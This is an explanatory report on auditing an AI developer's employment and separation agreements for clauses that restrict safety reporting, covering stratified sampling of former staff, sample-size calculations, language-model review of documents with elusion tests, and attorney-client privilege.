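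In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment about non-disparagement clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. Any such clause it offered would have to leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

The account of the employee who left in 2022 is strong evidence that at least one secret agreement existed, and McCandlish's statement shows that the non-disparagement terms were a company default, but neither shows how many people signed. Another former employee, who left in 2023, reported receiving no such offer, and companies often give severance only to people they dismiss. An auditor at Anthropic would therefore ask for the severance template and each foreign employment contract as they stood before 1 June 2024, then check severance payments for signers the company had not listed.

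## Grouping departures and choosing files

Anthropic put its non-disparagement terms mostly in severance agreements, and other companies also ask for different promises depending on how someone leaves. The auditor should therefore sample former staff separately from current staff, and group former staff by how they left.

A single random sample of everyone the developer has employed would probably miss the most unusual departures. Of the 2,600 people the hypothetical developer has employed, 600 have left, 15 of them under a settlement. If the auditor picked 60 of the 2,600 at random, only about 14 would be people who had left, and there would be about a 70% chance that none of the 15 who settled would be included.

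### Why the auditor draws whole files

The sampling unit is the leaver's file, which consists of all the binding documents that apply to one departed person. For L-214, who left the British subsidiary in May 2024, it would contain the offer letter, the UK-1 invention and confidentiality agreement, the equity plan and grant agreements, the handbook in force at the time, and whatever the subsidiary sent or offered when L-214 left. L-214 never signed some of these, so the auditor adds them from the version register.

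The auditor reads the documents together because one can change the effect of another. At OpenAI, for example, the rule that cancelled vested units changed the effect of the release. If the auditor drew a tenth of all documents at random, the chance of getting both documents in such a pair from one person's file would be about 1 in 100. If the auditor instead drew a tenth of the leavers and read everything in their files, the chance would be 1 in 10.

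### Random, stratified and judgmental selection

In random selection, the auditor draws files by chance, and each file has a known probability of selection. In judgmental selection, the auditor picks files for a reason, such as a large final payment. In stratified selection, the auditor divides the population into groups, called strata, and selects from each one separately, usually at random.

Stratifying works best when the files within each group are alike. According to the international standard on audit sampling, quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling*, the purpose of stratifying is to reduce the variability within groups. If everyone laid off in one round signed the same form, a few files will describe that group well.

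Judgmental selection is good for finding problems but can't measure how common they are. The Singapore accountancy institute, ISCA, gives the example of an auditor who tests every sale above S$10,000. The auditor learns about those sales but has no evidence about the smaller ones.

ISCA also lists haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system. It is a poor choice for staff agreements because people who pull files from a cabinet may avoid the thick ones without noticing, and nobody can check afterwards how they chose.

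### The State Department's 30 largest contractors

The US State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) used judgmental selection for its March 2015 review of contractors' confidentiality agreements. Press reports about such agreements had prompted the review. The OIG chose the 30 contractors with the largest dollar amount of department contracts, according to its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2015). It sent them a five-question survey, and all of them replied and supplied policies and handbooks, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Department of State Inspector General Issues Report on Contractor Confidentiality Provisions*.

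All 30 contractors had some kind of confidentiality agreement or policy. *Report Finds Shaky Whistleblower Support by Big Contractors*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, gives more specific counts. Thirteen contractors required employees to tell the company if a government auditor or investigator contacted them, and five had non-disparagement terms. Only six told employees that they could report directly to federal authorities. According to Government Executive's *Are State Department Contractors Shortchanging Whistleblowers?* (2015), every contractor said it had never enforced these provisions against someone who disclosed wrongdoing to the government, but the inspector general did not verify their answers.

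Lawyers summarised the State Department OIG's *Review of the Use of Confidentiality Agreements by Department of State Contractors* differently. Proskauer wrote that the review found none of the agreements overly restrictive, though it raised concerns about two types of provision. Inside Government Contracts' *SEC and State OIG Allege That Contractors Policies Procedures and Agreements Suppress* (2015) reported that the inspector general had faulted 13 contractors for policies with a chilling effect, and had also flagged separation and employment agreements. The office itself said only that some provisions "might have some chilling effect". The three recommendations listed on the review's official page were to send contractors a list of best practices, a hotline poster and a link to a video, and none required a contractor to change an agreement.

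Choosing the largest contractors was a reasonable way for a small team to cover a lot of money. The 30 had received roughly $4 billion in contracts in 2012, by POGO's account. The office surveyed all of them, so its counts for that group had no sampling error. But the review could not show how common such terms were among smaller contractors, which may be less likely to have a lawyer check their forms. The answers also came from the companies themselves, and a handbook doesn't show what an individual agreed to in a settlement.

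In 2016, too late for the 2015 selection to cover the contract, the department hired MSA Security to run a centre in Virginia that tests working dogs. The State Department OIG's *Management Assistance Report* (2018) found that MSA made its employees sign a confidentiality agreement that violated federal law because it had no exception for reporting fraud, waste or abuse to federal investigators. The inspector general recommended that the department end its contracts with MSA unless the company promptly withdrew or corrected the agreement and told its staff.

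### Who signed what at D. E. Shaw

To group departing staff, an auditor needs to know what makes their documents differ. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) describes how D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm with more than 750 employees, gave people different documents depending on how they left.

| How the employee left | Main exit papers before September 2019 | Main exit papers afterwards |
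|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily, with no non-compete agreement | Exit letter | Exit letter |
| Voluntarily, with a non-compete agreement or a payment after leaving | Exit letter | Termination agreement that made payment depend on a release |
| Involuntarily | Termination agreement that made payment depend on a release | The same |

The exit letter reminded departing staff that most of their employment agreement remained in force. For investment professionals in the quantitative trading units, it also repeated the confidentiality clause. Until 2019, that clause barred staff from sharing confidential information with outsiders unless the firm authorised it or the law required it, with no exception for voluntary reports to the SEC.

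The release required people leaving the firm to state that they had not filed a complaint against it with any government agency. About 400 people signed such a release between August 2011 and June 2023, in return for deferred pay and other benefits sometimes worth millions of dollars. If people who left voluntarily under a termination agreement didn't sign the release, or signed and then revoked it, they had to return any deferred pay they had already received and cover the firm's legal costs of recovering it. People who left involuntarily could also receive extra benefits for signing, such as several months' salary and help finding a new job.

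Managing directors also signed supplements to their employment agreements that required them to sign a release to receive certain profit-sharing payments after they left. A few other employees signed letter amendments with a similar condition. Most people's employment agreements did not mention the release, so an auditor who traced references from a typical one would not have found it. The SEC noted that managing directors and people with non-compete agreements generally had more access to confidential information. The firm was therefore asking for the release from many of the people most likely to know something worth reporting.

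The firm also corrected its documents at different times:

- On 15 March 2017 it emailed all staff that no policy or agreement stopped them from going to regulators, and put similar wording in its code of ethics, handbook and internal reporting policy.
- In April 2019 it added an exception to its employment agreement, and by September nearly all current staff had signed the new version.
- In June 2023, during the SEC's investigation, it revised the release, and it used the new version from July.

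Someone dismissed in 2021 could therefore have had to declare that they had made no complaint, even if their employment agreement and handbook both allowed reports to regulators. An auditor who read only the employment agreement would have thought the problem was solved.

Starting in September 2023, the firm tried to write to everyone who had left and signed a release since 15 March 2017, and to people who had joined after that day and left without signing the new employment agreement. The order mentions no letters to people who signed a release before 15 March 2017. Someone who left in 2015 would have received neither the 2017 email nor a letter, even though their promise of confidentiality had no end date.

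D. E. Shaw paid $10 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC knew of one former employee whom the agreements had at first discouraged from contacting it.

### Strata for an AI developer

At D. E. Shaw, a departing employee's documents depended on how the person left, whether they were due money, their rank, their team and the date. These factors could also matter at an AI developer, as could a few that relate more directly to safety reports.

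| Characteristic | Why it may matter | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of departure | The company has more reason to seek promises from people it dismisses or is in dispute with | HR system, payroll, legal matter files |
| Period | The wording changed over time | Version register, start and end dates |
| Country and legal entity | Subsidiaries and acquired companies may use their own forms | HR system, purchase papers |
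| Seniority and equity | Senior people negotiate, and large holders have more to lose | Job history, equity administration system |
| Work on safety | These people are more likely to know of a danger | Team history, author lists of safety papers |
| Earlier complaints | The company may have wanted to keep the complaint quiet | Hotline log, legal matter files |
| Refusal to sign | The person may have objected to a particular clause | E-signature log, cancelled equity, emails |

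Dividing 600 leavers by five kinds of departure, three periods, three legal entities, two levels of seniority and whether they worked on safety would produce 180 groups, which is far too many. It is more practical to group them mainly by kind of departure and then check that the sample covers the other characteristics. If the sample included no one who had worked on safety in the London office, for example, the auditor could add a few such files by judgment. The auditor should report those files separately and leave them out of any estimate.

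Involuntary leavers need their own group because some may have lost their jobs in a dispute over safety, and because the company's wording can hide the fact that they didn't choose to leave. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it "parted ways" with the three. An auditor who found only those words in an HR system might group them with the resignations.

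L-214's recorded reason for leaving is "resigned", but the file would belong with the settlements if the legal matter files showed that L-214 had threatened a claim and accepted money to drop it. Each person should be in only one group. Someone who was dismissed and later settled goes with the settlements, which are fewer and more likely to have unusual terms.

After these corrections, the hypothetical developer's 600 departures consist of 400 ordinary resignations, 120 layoffs, 40 dismissals, 25 negotiated senior exits and 15 settlements. The last four groups total 200 people, which happens to equal the estimated number of separation agreements. These may not be the same people who signed, because some who were dismissed may have refused and some who resigned may have signed.

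### Offers that people did not sign

An auditor who collects only signed agreements will miss everyone who refused to sign, and some of those people may still be bound. An offer that requires someone to sign within 60 days or lose their shares is a binding document because it imposes that condition whether or not they accept.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a May 2024 message in which OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". People who had refused to sign also needed that assurance.

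People who refuse are also more likely to have read the terms closely. Their emails with the company may show which clause they objected to and how the company replied. Sometimes the company makes a second offer without that clause, so the file should contain every offer the person received, in order.

Unsigned offers can be hard to find because many systems are designed to store completed agreements. The auditor can search the e-signature log for documents that expired or that the recipient declined, then compare the departure list with the signed releases. Anyone who left with vested equity and no release on file may have refused to sign one, or the company may never have offered one.

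### Dividing 150 files between the groups

Suppose the auditor has time to read 150 leavers' files. The simplest method is proportional allocation, which gives each group the same share of the sample as of the population. Allocation by risk takes more files from the groups where unusual terms are more likely or would matter more. With that method, the auditor would read the file for every dismissal, negotiated senior exit and settlement, and divide the remaining 70 files between resignations and layoffs.

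| Group | Leavers | Files read, proportional | Files read, by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resignations | 400 | 100 | 40 |
| Layoffs | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Dismissals | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Negotiated senior exits | 25 | 6 | 25 |
| Settlements | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 600 | 150 | 150 |

Under proportional allocation, the auditor reads only four of the 15 settlements. If just one of the 15 barred someone from speaking to a regulator, the auditor would miss it 73% of the time. Allocation by risk removes that danger, provided the auditor can read all 15 and recognises the clause. The auditor may not recognise it, though. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, warns that auditors can examine every item and still fail to detect a problem.

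Allocation by risk checks ordinary resignations less thoroughly. If eight of the 400 resignation files contained a hidden restriction, a sample of 100 would miss all eight about 10% of the time, and a sample of 40 about 43%. Allocation by risk is still the better choice here, because someone who resigned on unusual terms probably negotiated or was in a dispute, and the auditor has already moved the known cases into other groups. If the records of negotiations and disputes were poor, it would be wise to read more resignation files.

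The auditor reads 30 layoff files under both methods, but allocation by risk covers a quarter of the layoffs and only a tenth of the resignations. People who are laid off are more likely than those who resign to receive severance and sign a release. These releases are often identical within a round of layoffs, so the auditor should take some files from every round.

Allocation by risk makes the totals misleading unless the auditor adjusts them. Suppose the auditor finds a non-disparagement clause in 2 of the 40 resignation files, 6 of the 30 layoffs, 20 of the 40 dismissals, 15 of the 25 senior exits and 12 of the 15 settlements. That is 55 of 150 files, or 37%. But each resignation file represents 10 people, each layoff file represents four and each other file represents one, so the estimate for all leavers is 20 + 24 + 20 + 15 + 12 = 91 of 600 people, or 15%. Reporting only the 37% would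 therefore exaggerate the problem. The 15% corrects for this, but on its own it would hide that four in five people who settled had signed the clause.

### Rules for the draw

The auditor should choose the files, not the company. If the company picks them, it can offer its tidiest ones, and even an honest administrator may skip a person whose papers are difficult to find. The auditor can draw the resignations and layoffs as follows:

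1. Obtain the company's final departure list, assign each person to a group, and keep an untouched copy.
2. Roll dice in front of the company to produce a number, called a seed.
3. Use software with that seed to put the codes in each group into random order.
4. Take the first 40 resignations and the first 30 layoffs.
5. Record the list, the seed, the software and its version, and the full random order.

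A seed is the starting number for a random number generator. Anyone with the same seed, list and software can repeat the draw and get the same files. If the company knew the seed before it finished the list, it could work out which positions would be drawn and put harmless files there. If the auditor chose the seed in private, critics could say that the auditor had tried several until one produced a convenient sample.

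The auditor should tell the company which files it has drawn only when it is ready to collect them. Two working days might be enough for the company to produce papers from its own systems. With more time, someone could correct a bad file before handing it over, perhaps by sending the leaver an amendment. Short notice is less useful for the 80 dismissals, senior exits and settlements, because the company can guess from the start that the auditor will want them all. The auditor should therefore request those first and take copies directly from the e-signature service where possible. Documents at outside law firms will take longer, and the settlements may have confidentiality terms that restrict access.

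When a file can't be found, the auditor reports it as missing and doesn't replace it. The same principle applies in financial audits. The Australian text of the international sampling standard, published by the country's auditing standards board (AUASB), requires auditors to count an item as a failure if they can't test it by any suitable method. It allows a replacement only if the test doesn't apply to the item. For example, if someone in the sample turned out to have moved between two subsidiaries without leaving the group, the auditor could replace them with the next code in the random order.

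Replacing missing files would limit the sample to people whose papers survived and leave out anyone whose file a lawyer had removed during a dispute. If only part of a file is missing, as may be true of L-001's, the auditor should read the rest and list the missing documents.

The auditor can show how much the missing files matter by calculating the lowest and highest possible results. Suppose that 3 of the 40 sampled resignation files are missing, and 2 of the other 37 contain the non-disparagement clause. The share with the clause is 5% (2 of 40) if none of the missing files has it, and 12.5% (5 of 40) if all three do. Across all 400 resignations, that is 20 to 50 people, before allowing for sampling error.

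## How many files to read and what a clean result proves

The auditor in the last example read 150 files because there was time for 150. Whether that is enough depends on what the auditor wants to find. A "bad file" here means a leaver's file containing a restriction on reporting safety concerns. Even one is worth knowing about, so a sensible aim is a 95% chance of drawing at least one if a given share of all the files are bad.

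### Calculating the sample size

Suppose 5% of the files in a large population are bad. One file drawn at random has a 95% chance of being fine, and two have a 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% chance of both being fine. For n files the chance is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, and the auditor wants it to be 5% or less. With 58 files it is 5.1% and with 59 it is 4.8%, so the auditor needs 59. For any share p of bad files, the formula is

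n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. If 1% of the files are bad, n is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. The size of a large population hardly matters: the answer is about the same for 10,000 files as for 100,000.

The hypothetical developer's 400 ordinary resignations are a small population, so the formula is only approximate. Suppose 4 of the 400 signed a restrictive agreement. If the auditor reads 59 files, 341 remain unread, and the sample misses all four only if all four are among the 341. The chance is 341/400 for the first, then 340/399 for the second, and so on:

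341/400 × 340/399 × 339/398 × 338/397 = 0.527

A sample of 59 therefore misses all four about 53% of the time. To get that chance down to 5%, the auditor has to read more than half the files. Reading 210 leaves it just above 5%, and reading 211 brings it to 4.9%.

| Bad files among 400 | Chance that a sample of 59 misses them all | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 55 |
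| 8 | 28% | 124 |
| 4 | 53% | 211 |
| 2 | 73% | 311 |
| 1 | 85% | 380 |

A clean sample puts an upper limit on the number of bad files, but it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that there are none. If 18 of the 400 files were bad, a sample of 59 would miss them all 5.3% of the time, and if 19 were bad, 4.5% of the time. After 59 clean files, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 18 of the 400 are bad. The allocation by risk in the last example included only 40 resignation files, and if all 40 were clean, the limit would be 27. The auditor should publish this limit, because most people who read "we found no restrictions" will assume there are none.

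The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every bad file. If the reader overlooks one restriction in five, the chance that a sample of 211 misses all four rises from 5% to 11%. And the result covers only the group the auditor sampled. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), the New Zealand text of the international sampling standard, allows auditors to project a sample's results only to the stratum it came from, so 59 clean resignations are no evidence about settlements.

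### Is any rate of restrictive agreements tolerable?

Financial auditors often accept a few failures when they test whether staff follow a procedure, such as getting a manager's approval for each payment. They first set a tolerable rate of deviation, which the PCAOB defines as the highest failure rate the auditor would accept without changing the planned assessment of risk. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British text of the international standard, the auditor sets this rate and then seeks assurance that the true rate is no higher.

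The PCAOB suggests a tolerable failure rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more when there is other evidence. In its example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor tests 60 items, almost the same as the 59 above. If the auditor finds no failures, they may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low, but with two or more failures they may conclude that it is too high.

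For the developer's 600 leavers, a tolerable rate of 5% would mean accepting up to 30 restrictive agreements. Financial auditors can accept a rate like that because a failed procedure doesn't necessarily put an error in the accounts. As the PCAOB's standard points out, a payment with no record of approval may still be proper. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because a restrictive agreement is itself what the audit is looking for.

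One such agreement can matter a great deal. In 2010 and 2011, an employee of Anheuser-Busch InBev's Indian subsidiary warned the company that a sales promoter might be making improper payments to officials. He lost his job in early 2012 and signed a separation agreement late that year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Anheuser-Busch InBev SA/NV* (2016), he had been talking voluntarily to SEC staff but stopped because he believed the agreement prohibited it and that a breach could cost him $250,000. He resumed only after the SEC issued a subpoena. The company had about 155,000 employees and had used the same or similar wording in other agreements, so a sample of those might have revealed the wording without including his.

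The tolerable number of clauses that restrict reporting should be zero. Thirty of them might silence nobody, since most people who sign one have nothing to report, but the auditor can't tell from the agreements who does, and a company has more reason to press those people for silence. A tolerable rate is still reasonable for record-keeping, because nobody is silenced if, for example, 3% of files lack the form confirming that someone read the handbook.

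A tolerance of zero is compatible with the financial standards. The PCAOB accepts sampling because reading everything is seldom worth the cost, but says that when the consequences of a mistake are too serious to accept the uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data". It also tells auditors to examine each item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling.

A single bad file should change the plan. The FRC text advises auditors to look for a feature the failures share, such as a location or a period, and lets them extend the test to every item with that feature. If L-214's file contained a restriction, the auditor could read the file of everyone who left the British subsidiary around May 2024 or dealt with the same lawyer. The company may say the file was a one-off, but under the standard auditors can treat a failure as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances",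 after further work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest.

### Sampling or reading everything

The main argument for sampling is that it saves time. If one leaver's file takes three hours to read, 211 files take 633 hours and all 600 take 1,800, about a year's work for one person. Sampling also intrudes less on privacy, because the auditor reads fewer people's files. And since most people signed a standard form, an auditor who has read 100 files from ordinary resignations will learn little from the next one.

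The last argument has the same weakness as relying on templates, because the auditor is looking for untypical files and can't know which those are without opening them. Sampling also saves less when bad files are rare. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of two bad files has to read 311 of the 400 resignations, and might as well read the remaining 89 to eliminate sampling error.

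With 600 leavers, reading every file by hand is slow but possible. Reading the developer's 12,000 signed documents by hand is much less practical, because at 15 minutes each they would take 3,000 hours. Software can read them all in much less time, so the auditor can reserve human reading for the 80 dismissals, senior exits and settlements, a random sample of the rest, and whatever the software finds.

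### Reading 12,000 documents by machine

The work has four steps:

1. Extract the text, as when comparing signed copies with the version register. The software should also list every file that yields little or no text, such as a password-protected one, so that a person can open it. Otherwise an unreadable agreement will look like a harmless one.
2. Group identical texts in the same way, so that a lawyer needs to read only one copy of each.
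3. Flag clauses. The auditor asks a language model whether each document penalises criticism of the company, or requires permission or notice before someone contacts a government agency. The model has to quote the passage it relies on, and a simple program can confirm that the passage is really in the document.
4. Check by hand. A lawyer reads every flagged document and a random sample of the others.

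The groups from the second step help test the third step. If the model flags 40 of 50 copies of the same text, it is wrong about either the 40 or the other 10, and a lawyer can find out which by reading one copy.

A phrase search would be a poor substitute for the language model. None of the passages the SEC quoted from the Anheuser-Busch InBev agreement mentions the SEC or any other agency. They require secrecy about the company's information and the agreement, with no exception for voluntary reports to a regulator. An auditor who searched for "Securities and Exchange Commission" would not have found them. A missing exception is also hard for a language model to detect unless the auditor asks about it. So the auditor should ask separately whether each confidentiality clause has an exception for reports to regulators, and compare the answers with the version register.

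Auditing standards for such tools are only starting to appear. On 11 November 2026 the international standard-setter published the first of four guides on managing the quality of AI tools in audits, according to ISCA's *International News*.

### Checking the documents that the software did not flag

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the software found, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant. If 100 documents contain a restriction and the software flags 160 documents, 80 of which contain one, recall is 80% and precision is 50%. Recall matters more here because a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in minutes, but nobody will notice a missed clause.

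The auditor doesn't know how many relevant documents there are. Suppose the software flags 900 of the 12,000, leaving 11,100. The auditor draws 300 of those at random, and a lawyer who reads them finds no restriction. Litigation lawyers call sampling the unflagged documents an elusion test. They often prefer it to sampling the whole collection when relevant documents are rare, because a sample of the whole collection would contain too few of them to be useful, as ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains.

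The formula from the start of the section also gives an upper limit on how many of the 11,100 unflagged documents contain a restriction. If a share p of them did, the chance of drawing 300 without finding one would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, or about 110 documents. So if a sample of 300 contains no restriction, up to about 110 of the unflagged documents could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

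How bad 110 misses would be depends on how many of the 900 flagged documents lawyers confirm. If they confirm 600, recall would be 600/710, or 85%. If they confirm only 100, it would be 100/210, or 48%. The auditor can read more unflagged documents, but would need a sample of about 2,870 for a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten misses. It makes more sense to read every unflagged separation and settlement agreement, along with the copies that match no known version, and draw the random sample from the rest.

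Even a couple of misses in a large sample can be serious. In a lawsuit between O2COOL and Deal Genius, Deal Genius checked 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had set aside and found two that it should have handed over, according to the court opinion on FindLaw. If the sample was typical, the full set held about 490 such documents. Because that estimate is based on only two documents, the true figure could easily have been 60 or 1,700.

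The test also can't detect mistakes by the people who read the flagged documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant, and a sample of the unread documents suggests that they include another 80,000, so recall appears to be 76%. But samples of the documents the reviewers read show that they wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant ones and wrongly accepted 25,000 irrelevant ones. Recall is really 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. In April 2025 a federal court in New Jersey refused to let a party in a case about insulin prices sample only the unread documents, and ordered samples from the full set.

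The remedy takes little work at the hypothetical developer. If the first lawyer dismisses 300 of the 900 flags, a second lawyer can read all 300 without knowing why the software flagged them or what the first lawyer decided.

### What recent studies found about accuracy

*Beyond the Bar*, an early study, tested GPT-4 in a live legal matter, using the same kind of written instructions that lawyers give to human reviewers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested newer models, but none of those described here used agreements between an AI developer and its staff.

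In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison using 45,004 documents from an opioid manufacturer's archive. A generative AI tool and a 24-person team using older machine-learning software each classified the documents (the team's size is from Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*). An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, recall was 87.7% for the AI tool and 64.4% for the team. Precision was 28.6% for the tool and 39.2% for the team.

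*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data and argued that these figures aren't comparable. The team's result counted only documents that both the software and a human reviewer had selected, while the AI tool's result had no human filter. With the human filter on both, recall was 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the AI tool. With no filter on either, recall was 97.2% and 88% respectively, although the older software selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the total, to reach that figure. Cormack and Grossman developed a rival method, which also did well in their tests, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their objection is sound.

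The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the AI tool's recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%. The expert's judgement is also open to question, since Cormack and Grossman found that the reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert thought relevant, while the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers had accepted. An auditor should expect similar disagreement about whether a vague clause restricts anyone, and should write down what counts as a restriction before any person or program starts reading.

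Tests on contracts are closer to the auditor's task. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could find 41 types of clause in 102 commercial contracts. The four proprietary models wrongly reported no related clause in about 1% to 7% of cases, and the worst open model did so in 31%. Accuracy was lower for rare and long clauses, which is a problem for this kind of audit because an unusual promise in one person's settlement is likely to be both.

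*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading commercial models on 24 public contracts in which lawyers had labelled 508 items. Recall was between 86% and 90%, and precision between 69% and 78%. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall and the lowest precision, a trade-off that suits an auditor. The researchers work for Onit, which developed the sixth model in the test and reported that it performed best overall. They gave no margins of error, and 24 contracts is a small sample.

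A company may refuse to send staff agreements to an outside AI provider. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested open models that can run on ordinary computers inside an organisation. The models had to decide whether each of 123 non-disclosure agreements supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 statements. The best model was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 86.9% for an older model trained specially for the task. All the models were much weaker at recognising contradictions, which were rare in the data, and an auditor who tests the statement "the worker may report to a regulator" needs a model that can recognise them. The models' confidence was also mostly a poor guide to whether they were right, so the auditor can't safely check only the answers a model was unsure about.

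Finding a clause is also easier than identifying all its problems. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a test on Japanese model contracts, Anthropic's Claude Opus covered 47.5% of the points on the lawyers' checklists, and the open models covered 17% to 27%. A lawyer should therefore interpret the flagged clauses.

Developers have released stronger models since some of these tests, and the newer ones probably miss less. The auditor can measure how much the software misses by hiding 50 agreements with known restrictions among the developer's documents before running it. If the software flags all 50, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of restrictions of that kind. The test covers only the kinds of restriction the auditor has thought to plant, so the hidden agreements should include real ones from other companies, such as one with the Anheuser-Busch InBev wording.

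### Documents that are not on the list

Neither sampling nor machine reading can find a document that is missing from the list.

Suppose again that an outside law firm holds 30 separation agreements that are missing from the developer's files. Even if all 30 barred the signer from talking to a regulator, the auditor could read every file the developer has, or search them with software that has perfect recall, and still get a clean result. The auditor has to get the law firm's files too, and the firm may say that some of them are privileged.

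## What legal privilege allows a company to withhold

The law firm with the developer's 30 missing agreements might argue as follows:

1. Lawyers wrote the agreements.
2. The law protects communications with lawyers.
3. Therefore the law protects the agreements.

In American law, attorney-client privilege covers only confidential communications made to get legal advice. A company that sends a separation agreement to a departing worker is not asking its lawyer for advice, and it can't keep the text confidential from the person who has to sign it. The agreement is therefore not privileged, and neither is an offer letter or a handbook, even if a lawyer wrote it.

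Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a lawyer and a client for legal advice. In *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, observed that most of the disputed documents were not such communications and so were never privileged. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer who worked with the heirs of Superman's creators, had treated everything he discussed with them as privileged, whether he was acting as their lawyer or their business adviser.

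The law firm's argument is valid for some other documents, including an email asking a lawyer whether a clause is lawful, the lawyer's memo in reply, a draft that only the company and its lawyers saw, and the lawyer's notes on how far to give way in a negotiation. The auditor can usually do without these documents because a private draft or memo binds nobody, though a memo warning that a clause was risky could show that the company knew about a problem. The auditor can ask for a draft that the company's lawyer emailed to the worker's lawyer, because it is not confidential from the other side.

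The company could refuse to show an outside auditor a document even without privilege. Privilege gives it a better reason to refuse, because voluntarily sharing a privileged document may let other people demand it later. Sharing an agreement that was never privileged doesn't carry that risk.

The law firm still needs the company's permission to release the 30 agreements, because a lawyer's professional duty of confidentiality covers much more than privileged communications. The auditor should therefore ask the company to instruct the firm in writing to release them.

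### Facts, advice and documents that contain both

The leading American case on a company's attorney-client privilege is the Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). After accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug manufacturer Upjohn had made payments to government officials, the company's general counsel sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed staff. The tax authorities demanded the answers and his interview notes. The Court held that privilege covered what employees told the lawyers, even if the employees were too junior to act on the legal advice.

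The Supreme Court also held in Upjohn Co. v. United States that privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. Upjohn had given the tax authorities a list of the people its lawyers had questioned, and the authorities could interview them. Similarly, the developer's lawyers can withhold a memo about the US-1 confidentiality agreement, but the developer can't claim privilege over the fact that recruiters used that form until August 2023.

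*Upjohn* is still the framework for federal cases, though the Court did not decide whether privilege covered interviews with seven former employees. State courts can apply their own rules. A California appeals court declined to follow *Upjohn* on state-law grounds in 2003, so an auditor in California should get local legal advice.

Many documents mix facts with advice. If a lawyer has written comments in the margin of a release template, the comments are probably privileged, but the text that the company sent to workers is not. The auditor can ask for a clean copy or take one from the e-signature system.

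Whether a version register made by a lawyer is privileged depends on why it was made. If the company wanted it for routine administration, the claim to privilege is weak. If the lawyer compiled it to advise on whether old forms broke the law, it may be privileged, even if the personnel department later used it to replace the forms. Privilege does not protect facts such as the forms' dates and wording, so the auditor can still rebuild the register from signed copies.

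A spreadsheet of disputes might list each worker's name, the date of the claim, whether the parties settled, and the lawyer's estimate of the company's chances. The company can copy the first three columns into a new file and withhold the estimates.

The most awkward case is a message from the company's lawyers that also binds the staff who receive it. Upjohn, for example, told managers to treat its investigation as highly confidential and to discuss it only with employees who might help. A company could argue that such an instruction, though binding, is part of a privileged communication. The auditor can ask for only the confidentiality instruction, not the questions that followed it. The SEC's case against KBR concerned similar wording, so an auditor should question a refusal.

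### Protection for material prepared for litigation

Company lawyers may also rely on a separate rule, called the work-product doctrine by American lawyers and litigation protection in this report. It covers material that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation.

| | Attorney-client privilege | Litigation protection |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Confidential communications between client and lawyer for legal advice | Material prepared because of expected litigation, including some by non-lawyers |
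| Example | An email asking whether a clause is lawful | An estimate of L-214's chances of winning a claim |
| Whether an opponent's need can overcome it | Generally not | Sometimes for factual material, almost never for a lawyer's opinions |
| Whether showing it to an outsider ends it | Usually | Usually only if the outsider is an opponent or likely to pass it to one |

To decide whether work-product protection covers a document, most federal appeals courts ask whether someone created it because of expected litigation. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, is stricter and asks whether litigation was the main reason for creating it. A standard release would probably fail both tests, because the company would have written much the same form without any particular dispute in mind. A settlement agreement arises from a dispute, but the company has already given it to its opponent, which usually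 waives the protection.

### What a company risks by showing a document to an auditor

Waiver means giving up a legal protection, which a company can do by accident. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Deloitte LLP* (2010) is the most useful case on disclosure to auditors. In a tax dispute with Dow Chemical, the government wanted three documents from Dow's auditor, Deloitte. Dow had supplied two of them after Deloitte said it needed them to give Dow a clean audit opinion. One was a memo by an accountant and an in-house lawyer, and the other was a legal opinion by outside lawyers. Deloitte had written the third document, a summary of a meeting with Dow and its lawyers.

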